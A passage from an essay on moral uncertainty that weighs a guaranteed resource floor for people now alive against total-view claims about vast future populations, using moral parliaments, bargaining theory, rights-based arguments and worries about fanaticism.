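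### A parliament of theories

Another approach replaces adding up scores with negotiation. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it, and then doing what the parliament decides. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a small minority therefore has some chance of getting its way, which gives the majority a reason to offer it a deal.

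Suppose 99% of the delegates represent the total view and 1% the person-affecting view, and they face the three options in the earlier table. Without a deal, there is a 1% chance that people now alive keep the whole universe. On the total view, that is as bad as a certain loss of 1% of the total, while the floor loses only 10^-11 of the total. The majority should therefore vote for the floor if the minority does too, and the minority should accept because its expected score rises from 0.01 to 0.9.

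This explains why parliaments tend to grant guarantees that take little from the majority, and it requires no common unit of value. But the minority gets the floor only because it could otherwise do something far more damaging. If nobody can propose keeping everything for people now alive, the minority can threaten only a 1% chance of the floor itself, and the majority has no reason to raise that chance to 100%. The minority would then have to offer votes on another issue, and almost any issue would do because the floor takes so little from the majority.

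Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the vote with a formula from economics. It starts with what would happen if talks failed, for example that one theory gets its way at random, with a chance equal to your credence in it. Let G be the gain from a deal on the total view and H the gain on the person-affecting view, with credences t and p. The best deal is the one that makes

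G^t × H^p

as large as possible. With the scores in the table, and if the parties may also agree on a mere chance of the floor, the result is the full floor whenever p is between about three in a million and 90%. At lower credences it is only a chance of the floor, which shrinks quickly as p falls. So bargaining makes it harder for a theory with a tiny credence to get what it wants, however cheap that is.

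The answer depends on what happens if the theories fail to agree, and on whether they bargain over all future decisions at once or one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred maximising expected choiceworthiness, although they found bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

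A simpler proposal is to divide your resources between theories in proportion to your credence in each. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor with 60% credence in a theory might give 60% of her earnings to the cause it recommends. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, starts from a similar division and then allows trades between the theories. If you had 1% credence in the person-affecting view, it would start with 200 million galaxies, a billion times what the floor needs.

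Uncertainty about the size of the universe might further strengthen the case for the floor. In the forum thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Wei Dai raises what may be a central open problem for these models. Before anyone knew how large the universe was, delegates for the total view should have been willing to trade influence over a small universe for more influence over a vast one. If ours turns out to be relatively small, even with 20 billion galaxies within reach, they may already have traded away their influence over it.

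### What people are owed

On a rights-based view, the eight billion people's claim to a share doesn't depend on a comparison of totals. Suppose we owe them that share because building advanced AI exposes them to risks they never agreed to. Withholding it would wrong them, but we don't wrong merely possible people by not creating them. The loss of 10^47 possible lives might make the future less good, but it is no reason to withhold what is owed, just as a borrower can't refuse to repay a loan because the money would do more good elsewhere.

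Most people who believe in rights think that rights give way when enough is at stake, and a defender of the total view will say that 10^47 lives must be enough. But the familiar examples, such as breaking a promise to save someone from drowning, involve rescuing people who already exist. It's much less clear that we may take what belongs to one person to create another.

Some settlers of distant galaxies may exist with or without a floor, and they could complain that it leaves them poorer. If the loss were spread evenly, each would give up a hundred-billionth of what they have, which is a ten-thousandth of a cent a year on an income of $100,000. Moral views that compare the strongest complaint on each side, rather than adding complaints together, would therefore favour the floor however many settlers there were.

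This argument covers only what people are owed. It supports the reserve better than the cap, and it may count against the bar on repeal, since later generations could claim a right to change the rules they live under.

Rights are hard to combine with other theories. Newberry and Ord note that it's unclear how to compare Kira's absolute ban on pork with gains and losses in welfare. If we treat an absolute right as infinitely important, then even the smallest credence in it is enough to require the floor, which is fanaticism in favor of the floor. Someone else could have a tiny credence that taking property for a reserve is absolutely forbidden, and we would have no way to weigh one infinity against the other. A parliament avoids this because delegates for an absolute theory get no more votes than our credence in the theory allows.

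### When tiny probabilities favour a floor

On the total view, forgoing 10^47 lives is a decisive objection to the floor only if the floor has no effect on the chance of a good future. If that chance is 50%, then under the break-even rule a floor that forgoes 10^-11 of future value has to raise the chance by only one part in 200 billion. If the floor has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a war that would otherwise have ended civilisation, then on Bostrom's figure it saves 10^49 lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as it forgoes. Russell describes a more extreme case of the same reasoning, in which lowering existential risk by one part in 10^24 would be better than saving 100,000 people directly, even on Bostrom's most conservative figures.

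The same reasoning can also count against a floor. A one-in-a-billion chance that somebody captures the institution enforcing it and destroys everything is also an expected loss of 10^49 lives. So on the total view, the size of the reserve hardly matters compared with the floor's effect on risk. Nobody can estimate that effect to one part in a billion, and reasonable people disagree about whether a floor would raise or lower the risk.

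Some philosophers would avoid fanaticism by ignoring any chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. On the total view, this could make the floor look worse by removing the unlikely benefit of preventing a war while keeping the small but certain loss of setting aside eight billion stars. Beckstead and Thomas object to such thresholds for a different reason. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that fell just below the threshold would be no better than a barely higher chance, just above it, of creating one life.

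At the other extreme, Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any finite one. For that person, 10^47 lives don't matter either, except as a tie-breaker. They would judge the floor by whether it raises or lowers the chance that somebody eventually achieves infinite value, if that is possible. Setting aside a few stars would hardly affect that chance, but the worst mistake in designing a floor would be to include a permanent rule that happened to forbid the necessary research.
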